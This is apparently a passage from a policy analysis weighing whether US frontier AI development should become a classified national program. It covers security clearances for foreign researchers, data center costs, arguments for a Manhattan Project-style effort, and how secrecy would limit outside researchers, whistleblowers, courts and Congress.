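By early December Congress had three major proposals, none of which had become law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills would give the government a statutory power over releases, which it lacked in June, but that power would not itself let the government make research secret.

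### Who could work there?

A classified AI program would immediately lose many researchers who are not U.S. citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate how many would be excluded. Even so, clearance rules are stricter than the June directive was.

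| Employee | Use of the models under the June 12 directive | Top secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen born abroad | Allowed | Possible, after vetting |
| Permanent resident | Allowed | Not available |
| Worker on a temporary visa | License required | Not available |

A noncitizen can occasionally get limited permission to see secret material, but not top secret material. Citizens with close relatives in China could also face long investigations or be kept out of some special access programs.

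The Manhattan Project shows that a government can bend its rules for someone it wants badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor, and Italy was then at war with the United States. The project also shows the risk of bending the rules, because Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, was a German refugee whom the British had vouched for.

Vetting is inexpensive but slow. In the hypothetical laboratory of 600 people, 30 knew a compartmented training recipe. At current prices, top secret investigations would cost the government about $177,000 for those 30 and about $3.5 million for all 600. Both sums are trivial for an AI company, but a researcher who must wait eight months for a clearance may take a job elsewhere.

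The vetting help in NSPM-11 could avoid part of this delay. If intelligence agencies checked a company's employees against their own records, the company could learn about a suspicious contact without making anyone wait for a clearance. It could also keep its foreign staff. But a private employer would be acting on secret information that the employee might never see or be able to dispute.

### Buildings, power and customers

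Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. That is about the size of the Pentagon's entire "Classified Programs" research request for fiscal 2027. A national project could spread the cost over several years, but Congress would still have to approve spending on a scale that is hard to conceal.

The data centers would be even harder to hide. A one-gigawatt data center would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its power lines and cooling equipment would show up in commercial satellite images. A classified AI project would therefore have to be an acknowledged program, like the B-21 bomber.

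Existing data centers might not be suitable, because the protections in the SL5 draft are usually easier to design into a building than to add later. If the government took over a company's data centers, it would also have to decide what to do about the customers already using them.

The largest difference between AI and stealth aircraft is who buys them. The U.S. government paid Lockheed to develop the F-117 and was its only buyer. AI companies raise private money because investors expect them to sell to the public, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." If the government classified such a model, it would have to replace the money from investors and customers or accept much slower development.

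Fable and Mythos suggest a compromise: a company sells a restricted version widely and gives the full version to a few trusted users. The company keeps the income and limits access to the most dangerous abilities. The weights still need just as much protection, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to give AI and data center companies multiyear contracts. In 2025 the consulting firm Gladstone AI studied what such a project would require. *America's Superintelligence Project* argued that today's laboratories and data centers are badly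 exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage, and that a project would need security built in from the start.

The strongest case for a classified program is that no company can withstand a major power's intelligence services alone. Competition also gives companies a reason to skimp on security and safety tests that slow them down. A single national project could stop work on a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival. It would also put elected officials, at least formally, in charge of a technology that might threaten the state.

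Others want the state to protect private companies without taking them over. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than leave it to business judgment. The companies would gain the government's knowledge of foreign spies, which they cannot buy, and would keep their staff and customers. But they would still be racing each other, and taxpayers would pay to protect private assets.

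RAND's security levels offer a more gradual approach, in which protection could rise as models become more dangerous. A company would not need level 5 for a model its rivals can already match. The weakness of this approach is that a company cannot put up a secure building in the month after a test shows that its model needs one.

Critics of the Manhattan Project comparison argue that a national project would alarm rivals more than it delayed them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would notice such an effort and might sabotage it or speed up its own. The bomb had a clear purpose and a definite end, whereas AI is a general technology that hospitals and banks already use. The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its main secret from Soviet spies.

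Centralization also creates a new target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even the voluntary reviews could attract hackers by gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems. A national project would put far more sensitive information in one place.

On the present evidence, state help for private companies is the most practical of these options. It avoids losing foreign staff and income from sales to the public, the most serious drawbacks of a classified project, and it could begin under existing law. The national project makes more sense if AI companies develop models that are too dangerous to sell at all. The companies would then lose that income anyway, and the public would have a stronger reason to want someone else in control. A narrow special access program is also feasible now, for example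 to protect government work on AI-designed cyberattacks.

### What outsiders could still see

Outside researchers would lose the most if frontier AI were classified. Anyone with an account can test a public model, and Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. In a classified program, only people granted access to the program could run such tests, and they could not publish the results.

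The 2026 framework already has part of this problem, since the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes independent checks by federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, but they depend on government contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

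Whistleblowers would have fewer people they could lawfully tell. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general. If information about the risk were classified, an employee who shared it with state officials without clearances could face prosecution. The lawful routes would mainly be inspectors general and certain members of Congress. Those might be enough for a report of fraud, but judging a warning that a model is uncontrollable would take technical experts, and few of them would have access.

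Courts could still hear cases, but with less evidence. The customer who challenged the June directive could quote from it because *Bloomberg* had published the letter. In a classified program, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold such evidence, as it did against the Area 51 workers.

Freedom of Information Act requests for government records would usually fail too, because properly classified material is exempt. On August 7 the watchdog group Protect Democracy used the act to request the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group said the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already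 going through the review.

Congress is the exception, because it might learn more from a formal program than it did from the improvised measures of 2026. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees 30 days before it starts a new special access program. Lutnick's letter came with no such notice. Six days after he sent it, House members were still asking who in the administration could restore access, as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows. In July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no rule required them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

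But Kessler answered those questions in public, where reporters, customers and rival companies could hear him. If the models had belonged to a special access program, he would have answered them in a closed room before a few members whose personal staff could not attend.
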